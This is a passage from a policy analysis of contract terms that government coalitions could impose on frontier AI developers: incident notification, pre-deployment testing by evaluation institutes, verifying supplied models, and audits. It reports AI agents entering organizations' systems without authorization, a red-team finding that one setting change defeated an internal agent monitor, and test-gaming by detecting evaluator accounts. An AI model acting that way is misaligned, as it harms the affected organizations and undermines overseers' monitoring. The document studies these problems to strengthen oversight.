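A pooled term could close this gap with one extra sentence requiring the developer to notify the coalition whenever any of its models enters a member government's systems without authorization, whether or not it sells that model. Because this term covers the whole company, an EU government would need to argue that it is linked to the model being supplied, and a court might disagree. But the burden on the developer is small. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by the time OpenAI appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry, it had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents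 involving its agents. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company would already notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner".

Coalition members can also make detection easier by giving each developer a list of their web domains. The developer can then search its agents' records for those domains, which takes far less computing than having a model read every record. Most matches will be innocent because government websites are meant for public use, so staff would need to examine only those in which the site refused the agent access or the agent tried to use a login.

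### Who disclosed first in 2026

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems five days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system without saying whose system it was. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents the next day and announced this publicly on July 21.

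OpenAI gave notice in the Hugging Face case one day after it knew, well within any deadline in the first table. The Medicare notice took 29 days. Hugging Face had already gone public and might have identified the attacker itself, so OpenAI had little to gain from waiting. A more charitable explanation for the slower Medicare notice is that OpenAI was working through a large backlog of old incidents in August, and its staff may not have had time to check each one quickly.

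In other cases, OpenAI spoke publicly about an incident only after someone else had. CNA reports that this happened with an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Reuters broke the news of the wiki takeover, and Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that unnamed employees had known about it for weeks. The six cases OpenAI volunteered on September 16 were also old. In the earliest, from October 2025, a model uploaded a file to a public website so that it could cite the file. The public learned of this about eleven months later.

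Other developers besides OpenAI have this problem. Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organizations' websites, according to Information Age. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* names Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as companies that reported incidents months after they happened.

There is less evidence about Google. The Ukrainian outlet bzh.life reports in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May 2026. It is unclear when Google found out and whether it told the companies before anyone else reported the incident.

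OpenAI has the longest list of known incidents, but it isn't necessarily the worst offender. It has been reviewing about 50,000 terabytes of data for signs of misbehavior, and a developer that searched less would have found less. Orr told the Australian inquiry that Anthropic had found no unauthorized activity in the country's government systems, "and we have looked". To compare developers fairly, a coalition would need to know how thoroughly each had searched.

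### Telling silence from compliance

Verification is the weakest point of an incident notification term, because a buyer that receives no notices can't tell whether the developer has had no incidents or is hiding them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without his company's email.

A simple improvement would be to require each developer to send a signed statement every quarter that lists its incidents or confirms that it found none, and describes what it searched. A false statement is easier to punish than a missing notice, particularly under laws such as the US False Claims Act. Buyers would also learn if a developer had not searched for incidents at all.

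The coalition can then compare those statements with what members learn from other sources. Suppose members hear of 20 incidents in a year from their own security logs, the press and other victims. If the developer had already reported 15 of them, it is probably reporting about three quarters of its incidents, so 60 notices that year would imply roughly 80 incidents. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too favorable if the developer reports a larger share of the incidents outsiders can see than of the rest, which seems likely. Twenty incidents is also a small sample, though a coalition would collect that many faster than any single member.

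These terms only work if the developer keeps records. The GSA clause's 90-day rule on preserving evidence doesn't help if the developer deleted the records before it noticed anything. If OpenAI had kept its agents' records for only 30 days, it could not have found the Medicare breach in August. Requiring developers to keep records for twelve months would be reasonable, judging by how late several of this year's cases emerged. This need not conflict with the limits on data use, because the relevant records come from the developer's internal tests.

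Storing records costs less than reviewing them. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 50,000 terabytes costs $1 million a month. OpenAI has said its review costs more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month. A coalition could probably get developers to store the records, but would find it harder to get every developer to pay for a review on that scale.

Penalties for late notice have to account for the chance that nobody finds out. If disclosing an incident would cost a developer $5 million in lost business and legal fees, and it sees a 20% chance of exposure if it keeps quiet, a purely commercial developer will disclose only if the penalty for hiding the incident exceeds $25 million. That threshold drops to $20 million if exposure would also bring the $5 million in other costs. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. A contract can set a higher figure,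 but courts in common-law countries may refuse to enforce a sum out of proportion to the buyer's interest in prompt notice. Raising the chance of exposure would help more, since at 50% the $25 million threshold would fall to $10 million.

Employees are the most likely to expose such incidents. Fried and Sabin note that OpenAI's framework lets staff go to senior leadership if they think an incident should be public. But Reuters reported that in the wiki case, leaders already knew. A shared contract term could let employees write directly to the coalition and forbid the developer from retaliating against them.

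Services Australia's own record suggests that buyers should not rely on deadlines alone. A federal audit found that the agency took at least 50 days after becoming aware of a data breach to notify Australia's privacy regulator in 117 of the 165 cases it reported between mid-2018 and mid-2025, according to iTnews. OpenAI's 29 days was shorter than the delay in any of those 117 cases.

### One notice to one contact point

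OpenAI sent its September 10 email to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. The agency's security staff first saw it about 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and did not confirm the weakness until the following Tuesday. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. On September 19, a minister's adviser asked whether the agency had involved the institute and was told it had not.

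Without a shared contact point, a developer serving twelve members might have to fill in twelve forms while its engineers were still trying to contain an incident. A coalition could avoid much of this by staffing one around the clock and having developers send it a single notice. The developer would state what happened and when, which model was involved, which members may be affected, and what it has done so far. Staff at the contact point would confirm receipt and pass the notice on within an hour or two to a named security office and evaluation institute in each affected country.

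Direct notice from the developer is more important when a government buys through resellers. If a developer has 72 hours to tell a cloud provider, which has 72 hours to tell an integrator, which has 72 hours to tell the ministry, the notice can take nine days even if every company meets its deadline. The developer should notify the contact point directly, with the reseller's duty to notify as a backup.

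Developers have legitimate concerns about confidentiality. A notice may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, and a shared office that collects such notices from several governments would attract attackers. A contract also cannot guarantee secrecy; the emails about the Medicare case became public because a senator asked for them. California has partly addressed this problem by exempting SB 53 incident reports from its public records law. The contact point could limit exposure by sending technical details only to the affected member and a short summary to the rest.

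Governments also have reasons to keep incidents secret. Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. A delay is sensible while engineers fix a vulnerability, but an open-ended veto would let a government hide its own weak defenses. The coalition could let either party delay publication for up to 30 days.

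Developers worry about liability because a prompt notice may contain admissions they later regret. An incident can also raise the question of criminal liability, as when Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the Medicare breach was a crime. A contract can't bind prosecutors, but it can provide that a notice is not an admission of fault and that the buyer won't terminate the contract merely because of an incident reported on time. It should keep the buyer's right to compensation, or developers could escape the consequences of careless security just by reporting the incident.

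The fear of over-reporting is partly about cost and partly about important notices being overlooked. An office that receives 500 notices a month will be at least as slow to read the important one as Services Australia was to read its mailbox. The coalition could therefore limit urgent notification to data breaches, serious harmful behavior by the supplied system, theft of its weights and unauthorized access to members' systems. For these, it could require a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Near misses and other incidents elsewhere in the company could wait for the quarterly statement, unless the developer's staff think the same failure could soon affect a member.

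OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Companies readily say this to angry politicians, so the statements are weak evidence of what they would sign. Their existing duties in California and the EU are better evidence, because developers already need staff and procedures to file these reports. Developers are most likely to resist a "reasonable suspicion" trigger and the routine listing of near misses, neither of which existing law clearly requires.

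## Pre-deployment access for government evaluation institutes

Pre-deployment access gives outside testers a chance to find a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard while the developer can still fix it, whereas an incident notice reaches the coalition only after something has gone wrong. Leading developers already grant this access voluntarily to the US and British governments. A coalition would want to require it, and might also want it extended to institutes in countries that have never had it.

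### What the clause has to settle

A clause that required only "access before deployment" would be nearly worthless, because a developer could comply by giving one official an hour's demonstration on the eve of the launch. A usable clause settles four points:

- who tests the model, which could be one institute, several, or every member of the Network
- how many days before release the testers get it, and whether "release" means the first outside customer or the general public
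- how deep the access goes, from the interface that customers use to a version that testers may retrain
- what follows from a bad result, such as a private report to the developer, a duty to fix the problem, a refusal to take delivery, or a delay for everyone

The depth of access probably affects what a test can find more than anything else. A tester who asks for help with a cyberattack through the ordinary interface and gets a refusal learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether the model could have carried out the attack. Testers can find that out by using a version with the safeguards off. This matters because jailbreaks get around safeguards, and someone who steals the model can remove them with further training.

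Testers can learn more if they can also read the model's internal reasoning and fine-tune it. The reasoning, which is the text the model produces on the way to an answer, sometimes reveals that the model has recognized a test. Fine-tuning access lets testers train the model a little further and measure how much more dangerous it becomes. The developer can provide both without handing over the weights, by running every version on its own machines and giving testers remote access. OpenAI now offers some private evaluators even more access, including to source code and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

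The consequences of a bad result are more contentious. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting such decisions to draw on outside assessments. But Anthropic might not sign a contract giving a group of foreign customers the same power.

The contract should state in advance which result triggers each consequence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the June suspension of Fable 5 because no formal test or agreed threshold preceded it. Anthropic therefore could not know beforehand what would count as too dangerous.

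### What developers already allow

CAISI, the US testing body, has the most formal arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in August 2024, and it has since renegotiated both to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on May 5, 2026.

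NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that experts from other US agencies can take part in the testing. The agreements allow testing in classified environments and cover testing after release. CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

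CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, which is good evidence that developers tolerate deep access, but an agreement with Washington has benefits that other governments can't match. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that corporate technology chiefs can treat the new agreements as "political insurance", since a developer out of favor in Washington is a risky choice for any company that wants federal contracts. An agreement with Canada's institute would reassure fewer customers. Even an American agreement offers incomplete protection, since the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk despite its agreement with CAISI.

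Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests models before release, again with developers' voluntary cooperation. In September 2025 OpenAI said that, for tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, it had given UK AISI versions of its models without safeguards and the internal reasoning of the software that monitors for misuse. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. This is about the deepest access a foreign government is known to have had, and OpenAI granted it even though no contract to sell models to Britain depended on it.

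| Arrangement | Who tests | Time before release | Depth | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI, with experts from other US agencies | No published figure | Often with safeguards reduced or off | Voluntary improvements |
| UK AISI testing | The British institute | No published figure | Varies; has included versions without safeguards | Voluntary improvements |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | US agencies | Up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" | Not specified | Nothing specified |

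RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, describes the standards for access to frontier models as fragmented, with developers setting them ad hoc for each outside party. That description fits the table. The fragmentation is a reason to want common terms, but it also means that a coalition has no standard text to copy.

### How the 30-day figure came about

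The best public evidence of how many days of pre-deployment access developers will accept is the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorize any mandatory license or preclearance.

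A contract that copied this wording would need to add a minimum, because "up to 30 days" is a maximum and a developer that gave the agencies two days would still fit the description. The 30 days also end when trusted partners get the model, not at the public launch. If those partners have it for two months before the launch, the government could have it for three.

The executive order's 30-day access period was a compromise. In May, Trump declined to sign a draft that allowed up to 90 days, although technology executives were already at the White House for the ceremony. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. Trump signed the 30-day version less than two weeks after the canceled ceremony. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) considers the length of access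 the only substantive difference between the two texts. An earlier draft would have made the testing mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

So the administration gave up 60 of the 76 days between the two positions, even though developers could refuse access anyway. This is only a rough guide to what developers will tolerate, because some of the resistance came from inside the White House, and only BGR appears to have reported the 14-day figure. Still, it suggests that a coalition of foreign customers is unlikely to get 90 days as a requirement if the developers' home government could not agree to request it voluntarily.

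Developers were friendlier in public. Anthropic called the order an important step, and The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI went further, calling for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by CAISI. The Decoder suspects that this was partly for business reasons, because mandatory tests would suit large companies and could keep cheap Chinese models out of the US market. Having called for mandatory tests, OpenAI can hardly object to them in principle, but it could consistently refuse to be tested by ten institutes instead of one American agency.

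### What has happened since June

On August 3, two days after the 60-day deadline, an official confirmed that agencies had finished the framework and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026)). The text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On October 13, the public still did not know which models the framework covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

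Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models have gone through the framework, how many days the agencies had with each, or whether any test delayed a release. A coalition couldn't copy the American trigger, because the threshold is classified. The coalition would need a public threshold, such as a minimum score on tests that its own institutes run.

People also disagree about how voluntary the framework is. The Center for American Progress argues that the June suspension of Fable 5, ten days after the order, turned the framework into a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*, written before the suspension, concludes that the framework's force will depend on whether Congress ties the review to procurement or export rules. On either view, developers cooperate because the US government has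 other powers over them that a coalition of customers lacks.

### The Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name in December 2025, when it narrowed its purpose to improving the science of evaluation.

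The first guide to good practice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is narrow. It covers existing tests that software can grade, such as multiple-choice questions. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how far a model helps people do harmful things, which make up much of what an institute would want to do with an unreleased frontier model. Members completed the guide around a meeting in Seoul in summer 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and plan to cover agents next.

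In the Network's first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, the US, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same three public tests on Llama-3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had already published. On a set of grade-school math problems, Singapore at first measured 89.9% accuracy, while the other two measured around 95% or 96%. The teams shared their code and found that they had cut off long answers at different points and extracted the final answers differently. After a correction, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

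Government institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions on a reading test, and its scores ranged from 73.3 when Britain ran the test to 82.7 when the United States did. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) concludes that small differences in method can have a large effect on results.

Later exercises were broader. One in 2025 tested two openly available models in ten languages. Another covered agents, looking at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Its aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists participants from every member except the United States.

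There appears to be no public record of the whole Network testing an unreleased model. The nearest precedents are from late 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In both cases the developer dealt with two institutes whose governments had already agreed to work together. Extending this to ten institutes would be a big step for the Network, which has so far practiced mostly on publicly available models.

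### The argument for giving all ten access

The case for Network-wide access rests on four premises:

- Tests before release prevent harm that later tests would not.
- Ten institutes find more than one or two do.
- Access for ten is not much riskier than access for two.
- Washington would let American developers grant it.

The case for early testing is convincing for the few models with dangerous new abilities and doubtful for routine releases. A ministry that worries only about its own use can wait a month and test the released product, but waiting doesn't protect it from criminals who use the model for hacking from the day of the launch. Early tests also help only if somebody acts on the results, and under the present agreements the developer decides whether to do so.

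More institutes should find more flaws, provided they look in different places. Suppose each institute has a 30% chance of finding a given serious flaw in the time available. Three institutes working independently would find it 66% of the time, and ten would find it 97% of the time. If all ten ran the same public tests in the same way, the chance would stay close to 30%. One way to divide the work is by language. In the 2024 exercise, Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, and the organizers thought native speakers would improve such tests.

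The objection is that the ten institutes differ greatly in skill and money. UK AISI is the world's best-funded government AI body, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, while some other members are much smaller. Even three capable teams needed weekly meetings and shared code to agree on a grade-school math score. Ten separate teams with 30 days might produce ten conflicting results, and a developer could quote the most favorable one. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision a test should inform. For the Network, this would mean giving each institute one job it does well, which is sensible but departs from the idea of ten full evaluations.

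The premise about risk is the weakest of the four. If each institute has a 1% chance of leaking something important during a test, ten of them have nearly a 10% chance of at least one leak. An average also obscures the risk from the least secure institutes. If eight institutes have a 1% chance and two have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 17%, and those two account for more than half of it.

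The developer keeps the weights in all of these arrangements. What else could leak depends on how much access the tester has. A tester with the ordinary interface could reveal the launch date and what the model can do, which would annoy the developer but harm few other people. A tester with access to a version without safeguards could leak the login to it or a list of working jailbreaks.

In *New AI Executive Order*, the lawyers Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) advise developers to insist on legal and technical protection against further dissemination before they show a model even to the US government, and mention espionage and public disclosure requests as dangers. Each of the ten jurisdictions has its own disclosure rules. Security clearances are another obstacle, because most foreign staff cannot take part in a test in an American classified environment. Developers might also hesitate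 to show a model with its safeguards off to the AI Office, the European Union's member of the Network, because it enforces the AI Act against them.

### Washington's permission

The premise about Washington seemed sound until September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models before the US government had tested them. A senior official said that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

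UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but had not received Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.1 to a group of US organizations and wrote that it was coordinating with Washington to extend access at home and abroad, according to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's report. This is consistent with a rule that US agencies test first, rather than a ban on foreign testing. But a developer that disagreed with the rule would have had to choose between withholding its model from UK AISI and going against the White House. The White House had shown its power over developers in June, when Anthropic got 90 minutes to comply with the suspension order, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

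The administration has since withdrawn the request, the Telegraph reported on October 11. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news, but neither the White House nor the developers had yet responded to confirm it. The reversal is encouraging for Britain but does not clearly help anyone else. Two days later, Conner still considered it unclear whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

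Developers have another reason to be careful with foreign access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that the cause of the June order is disputed, and that some people think Anthropic prompted it by sharing a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Even if that account is wrong, developers that have heard it will hesitate to give South Korea's institute a model with its safeguards off.

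A US-first rule also creates a timing problem. If American agencies take their full 30 days and the coalition's institutes can begin only after that, another 30 days of testing puts the launch 60 days after the model was ready. In the earlier worked example, the developer broke even at a delay of about 44 days. Simultaneous testing would avoid the problem, but it requires the permission that Washington withheld in September.

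### Three designs

The premises hold better for some versions of the term than for others. In the table, the coalition can give all ten institutes access before release, rely on one lead institute that shares its report, or require its institutes to test the model before delivery without restricting the public launch.

| | All ten before release | One lead institute before release | Delivery condition |
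|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes that see an unreleased model | Ten | One | None necessarily |
| Chance of a leak, at an invented 1% per institute | Nearly 10% | 1% | Much smaller for the public version; unchanged for one with safeguards off |
| Acceptance by developers | Unlikely for deep access | Plausible for an institute they already trust | Likely |
| Need for Washington's permission | For nine foreign institutes | For one, if it is foreign | Little for a model already on sale abroad |
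| Main weakness | Leaks and conflicting results | Members have to trust a report they cannot check | Criminals may get the model before the tests finish |

Giving all ten members access makes sense only through the ordinary interface, perhaps for the last few days before a launch. They could then try the model in their own languages and on their own tasks. These trials would be useful, but they wouldn't reveal much about dangerous abilities.

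Giving one lead institute deep access adds only one place where secrets could leak, but the lead may be limited in what it can tell the other members. Guidance from Canada's institute, as summarized by UK AISI, recommends openness about aims and methods but "selective disclosure" of sensitive material, such as successful jailbreaks and test data on cyber or biological weapons. A report edited this way omits the evidence a skeptical member would need to check it. Members could partly solve this by sending the lead their own tests to run, so that Japan, for example, gets the results it wants without connecting to the model. They could also send a few security-cleared staff to work at the lead's office.

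The choice of lead institute is political. UK AISI is the obvious candidate because of its skill and its record with developers, but Britain already has good access and less to gain from a coalition. CAISI has even better access, but it answers to the US Commerce Department, which issued the June order. A coalition of middle powers might do best to hire UK AISI to test on its behalf, even if Britain doesn't sign the pooled terms.

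The delivery condition is the least burdensome for the developer, which in the earlier example lost only $8 million in margin to 30 days of testing. It also needs little enforcement, since a developer that is slow to provide the model delays its own sale. But a developer that loses so little by waiting has little reason to hurry, and it may leave the coalition on last year's model for months. The clause should therefore set a deadline for both sides. The developer would provide the test version by the day of its public launch, and the institutes would lose the right to delay delivery if they had not finished after, say, 30 days.

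These designs can be combined. The delivery condition would be binding, and one lead institute would run the deep tests while the others used the ordinary interface. The contract could then offer faster delivery if the developer let the deep tests start before launch. A developer that gave the lead institute the model 25 days before launch, for example, could supply the coalition five days after launch. Early access would remain voluntary, which is closer to what developers have accepted so far than a duty would be.

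### Checking that the tested model is the one supplied

An institute can easily tell whether it has received access and how deep that access goes, but it is harder to tell whether the ministry later gets the same model.

The supplied model may differ from the tested one for harmless reasons. Developers often compress a model after testing to make it cheaper to run, using a process called quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. They may also change the hidden instructions sent with every question, or the software that screens requests. When Fable 5 returned in July, the service kept its name but sent some cybersecurity questions to an older model, so it gave different answers. When institutes deliberately test a model with its safeguards off, they have to test the supplied safeguards separately.

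Such differences are common. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services hosting Meta's Llama models with answers from Meta's published weights. Eleven of the services gave answers with a measurably different pattern. Those were mostly companies hosting another developer's model, which is also how many governments buy frontier AI.

A version identifier is the simplest way to tell whether the deployed model is the one that was tested. For the weights, it can be a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if any number in the file changes. The contract would require the developer to record the fingerprint at the time of the test, along with the compression used, the hidden instructions and the version of the screening software. The developer would also have to attach the identifier to every answer and announce any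 change. If the model runs on the government's own machines, staff can calculate the fingerprint themselves, and a cloud company that holds the weights could do so for its customers. If the developer hosts the model, the government has to trust the identifier it is given, though a false one would be a clear breach of contract.

Repeat tests can check whether the supplied model matches the one first tested. The institute keeps the questions and exact settings from the first test, then puts the same questions to the supplied model. Fixed settings are essential because the institutes in the 2024 exercise got different scores from the same model. If a model gets about 80% of 1,000 questions right, two runs can differ by up to about 3.5 percentage points through chance alone, by the usual 95% standard. With 10,000 questions, the margin falls to about 1.1 points. A repeat test will therefore catch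 a much weaker model or missing safeguards, but not a change that affects one request in 5,000.

The institute should run the repeat test from an ordinary ministry account at a time the developer can't predict. If the developer knows which account belongs to the institute, it could give that account a better-behaved version of the model, much as Volkswagen's engine software reduced emissions when it detected a test. Agencies that buy through a cloud provider have an advantage because the developer may not see individual customers.

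Keeping test questions secret is also difficult, because a developer that hosts the model sees everything the institute asks. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a set of 600 chemistry questions with CAISI, told FedScoop that governments need tests that models have not been exposed to, because models learn the widely distributed ones. The coalition's ban on training with government data should cover test questions. The institute can also withhold half of the questions until after the model is delivered. If the delivered model then scored 85% on the questions the developer had seen and 70% on equally hard ones it had not, the developer would need to explain the gap.

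A developer that updates its model every three weeks could not complete a full 30-day test of one update before the next arrived. A better rule is to run the automated repeat test overnight on each update and approve it if the scores stay within an agreed margin. A full test would be necessary only for new weights, a new model name or a result outside the margin. The developer would have to report new weights honestly, since a small amount of retraining can add a dangerous skill that the repeat questions don't cover.

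## Audit rights

An audit right lets an outsider examine a developer's records and question its staff to find out what it did with a ministry's documents, and how hard it looked for incidents before reporting that it had found none. An institute's repeat tests can detect changes in a model's answers but can't reveal either of these things.

An audit checks whether a company does what it claims or has promised, whereas an evaluation tests what a model does. Suppose a developer promises that two senior employees will approve every release of a model that is good at hacking. Testers can measure the model's hacking ability, but an auditor would have to read the approval records and question the two employees to find out whether they really make the decisions. Audits often include evaluations, for example when the auditor reruns some of the developer's tests to check whether it reported the results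 honestly.

In May 2026, for example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks its models pose. It found that the evidence in the section on AI that automates research did not adequately support that section's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. No test of the model could have revealed this weakness in Anthropic's reasoning, and METR did not find that the model itself was dangerous.

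A contract that grants only "a right to audit" leaves most of the important decisions to the developer. The clause has to specify who audits, what the auditor may see, how often audits happen, who reads the report, and what consequences the developer faces if it fails.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed plan for what auditors should see. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how far readers can rely on an audit. They range from the lowest level, where the auditor mostly believes what the company says, to the highest, where the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat.

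| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could conclude | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one model, plus a few internal documents | Standard tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal safety documents, past incidents, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | The developer ran the tests it reported and followed its own release rules in the cases examined | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
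| AAL-3 | Several years; all models, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | The developer had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs, checks of the chips themselves | The developer complied even if it was trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

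The authors stress that the cost figures are loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if the industry agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments.

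AAL-2 is the first level that would be of much use to a coalition. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on the developer's statements, and the coalition can get signed statements without paying for an audit. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, and also checks that the audited model is the one customers use.

Even so, an AAL-2 auditor works from samples and will miss some breaches. Suppose a developer has 50 training datasets, and government documents have ended up in five of them through carelessness. An auditor who examines ten datasets at random has about a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. If only one dataset contains government documents, the chance falls to 20%. If the developer picks the ten datasets, it can reduce the chance to zero. A contract should therefore let the auditor draw the sample, which does not disadvantage a developer that has complied.

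Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In the earlier worked example, the coalition's business was worth $600 million a year in margin, so a $1 million audit would use less than 0.2% of it. Developers have more reason to worry about losing engineers' time and exposing their secrets.

### What procurement can reach

Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before they buy AI for uses such as health and defense, and to specify each audit's level and scope and the auditor's qualifications. They see this as a middle way between passing a law for the whole industry and doing nothing. The requirement would create steady demand for auditors, who are scarce, and let agencies without AI experts rely on a shared assessment. They also think that careful developers are at a disadvantage today because careless competitors can make the same safety claims at lower cost, and that audits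 would help buyers tell the two apart.

Procurement terms, however strict, can't cover every frontier developer. Some don't sell to governments, and a few barely sell to anyone. Safe Superintelligence Inc., for example, does not prioritize selling products. These terms don't bind such a company, even if its models are more dangerous than the ones ministries use.

Another gap is the lack of a clear standard to audit against. Existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy but set few rules about what it must contain, so a developer with an undemanding policy can pass easily. A coalition is in a better position than a legislature starting from nothing, because its other contract terms can serve as the standard. An auditor can check whether the developer kept its test records for twelve months or left government documents out of its training data. A term like "acts responsibly"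 would be too vague for an auditor to use, as it was for bidders in the Dutch coffee case.

The proposal covers the whole company, on the grounds that a model can do harm when used internally, even if it is never sold. That is sound safety policy, but an EU buyer would struggle to link a company-wide audit to what it is buying. An audit of whether the developer has kept its promises in the contract is easier to defend, and it can still extend well beyond the products being bought. For example, to check compliance with a ban on training with government data, the auditor has to look at the training data of models that the coalition may never buy.

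Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. That is a reason to be careful with their estimates of benefits, though they are unusually frank about what each level can't detect.

### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who works through documents and a remote connection sees only what the developer sends. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, usually at a desk in the developer's offices. It focuses on how developers use AI internally because several of the 2026 incidents began there.

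Two trials took place before the proposal appeared. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The employee found that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR thought this would have been hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. In the second trial, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and the volume of material forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes.

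The trials suggest that a few skilled people can find real weaknesses quickly if they are given access. They are weaker evidence that embedded evaluators would catch a company that was hiding something, since both developers had invited the evaluators in.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a permanent arrangement with these terms:

- Evaluators see whatever the developer's own risk assessors can see, and the developer has to give a reason for refusing any other request.
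- They publish a detailed report at least once a quarter.
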